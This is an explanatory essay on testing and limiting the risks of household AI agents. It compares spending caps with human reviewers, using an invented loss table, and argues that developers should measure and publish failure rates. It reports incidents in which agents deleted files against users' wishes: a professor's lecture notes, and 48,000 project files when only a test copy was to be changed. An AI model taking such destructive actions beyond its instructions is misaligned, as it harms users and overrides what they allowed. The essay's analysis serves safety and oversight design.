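For household agents, choosing the test cases is probably the hardest thing to get right. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of meeting a failure that testers haven't yet seen. Testing can stop once that limit falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that each case is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. A developer can sample simulated inboxes that way, but users' real inboxes differ from simulated ones and keep changing. Mitchell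 and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions.

### Why the size of the loss matters more

All of these calculations count harmful actions without weighting them by severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. It leaves risk out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. In its tests of 15 models, most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation in simulated customer service was a wrong charge or refund, a mistake that a household agent that pays bills could easily make too.

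The same mistake can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on whether a copy survives. Cross (2026) reports that on November 4 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). He got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. A television production fared worse when an agent with access to its server reportedly erased months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

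Cross describes another case, from September, in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. At that pace, even someone who noticed after ten seconds and stopped it ten seconds later would still have lost more than 9,000 files.

The table compares four kinds of power a user might grant. It uses the nine harmful attempts a year from the earlier example, with every successful attempt causing the largest possible loss. The loss figures are all invented.

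| What the agent may do | Largest loss from one harmful action | Loss in an average year if the user catches 13.6% | Loss in an average year if a reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only, with no way to send data out | $5 of wasted time | $40 | $5 |
| Make changes that the user can reverse | $20 of time spent restoring things | $160 | $20 |
| Spend money, with a cap of $50 per purchase | $50 | $400 | $50 |
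| Take irreversible actions, such as large transfers | $5,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The better catch rate cuts the loss by a factor of eight in every row. Replacing unlimited transfers with capped purchases cuts it by a factor of 100. An inattentive user with the cap would lose at most $400 in an average year, while a user with the good reviewer and no cap could lose $5,000. Without the cap, a reviewer would have to catch about 99.1% of harmful actions to keep the loss to $400.

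The cap's advantage depends on how much there is to lose. If the account held only $200, a $50 cap would cut the largest loss by a factor of four, and the better reviewer would help more than the cap. The number of attempts would also vary between rows, because an agent that can only read or spend $50 would attempt different harmful actions from one that can transfer savings. For most people with savings, though, the gap between the largest possible loss and a tolerable one is much wider than the gap between a poor reviewer and a good one.

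A cap is also much easier to test. A user can try to make the agent spend $51 and see whether the payment software blocks the purchase. A fixed limit should work the same way every time, so nobody needs three years without a problem to trust it, although an update could still break it. The cap also needs to limit total daily or monthly spending, or the agent could make a hundred purchases of $50.

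Read-only access and reversible changes can be more dangerous than the table suggests. If the agent has any way to send data out, read-only access belongs in the bottom row, because nobody can make a medical letter private again after a stranger has read it. Anthropic's ten-point scale of harm gives its top score to harms such as leaking a company's entire source code. Reversible changes stay reversible only while the old copies exist. If a bin empties after 30 days and the user finds the problem after 70, the deletions are permanent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them, which makes the eventual harm worse.

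Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extraordinarily dependable software. They cited British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

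### What only developers could measure

If an agent fails in a particular way about once a year per user, a single user would wait a year, on average, to see it happen. A company with a million users would have about 2,700 of these failures a day. If an update doubled the rate, the company could see the change within a day, provided it could recognise the failures. It could also compare versions of the agent, types of task and levels of access, which no household can do.

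The data published so far lack at least one part needed to work out how much assurance the checks provide together. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. It can show how agents go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many actions produced those cases. Anthropic's sample has a known total of nearly a million tool calls, but the company sees each call in isolation and often can't tell what happened afterwards, or even whether a financial trade was real or simulated.

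A developer that hosts the whole agent could connect actions to their results. It could count how often users restore a deleted file, reverse a payment or claim a refund, as a share of all actions of that kind. This count would miss harm that users never noticed, so the developer would also need to examine a random sample of sessions, with the users' permission. Anthropic's severity grades can't replace that sample, because they cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged.

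Even complete data would have limits. A million users of the same model don't provide a million independent tests, because one new attack could work against all of them at once. An average could also mislead a user whose affairs are unusual, such as someone who manages an elderly parent's accounts alongside their own.

Rabanser and colleagues want AI companies to report and analyse incidents as other safety-critical industries do. In 2011, however, Littlewood and Strigini found that after two more decades of experience there was still little hard evidence about which development practices made software more dependable, and they named commercial secrecy as one obstacle. The first company to publish its agents' failure rate would probably look worse than competitors that published nothing. Requiring every large developer to publish its rate would remove that disadvantage.
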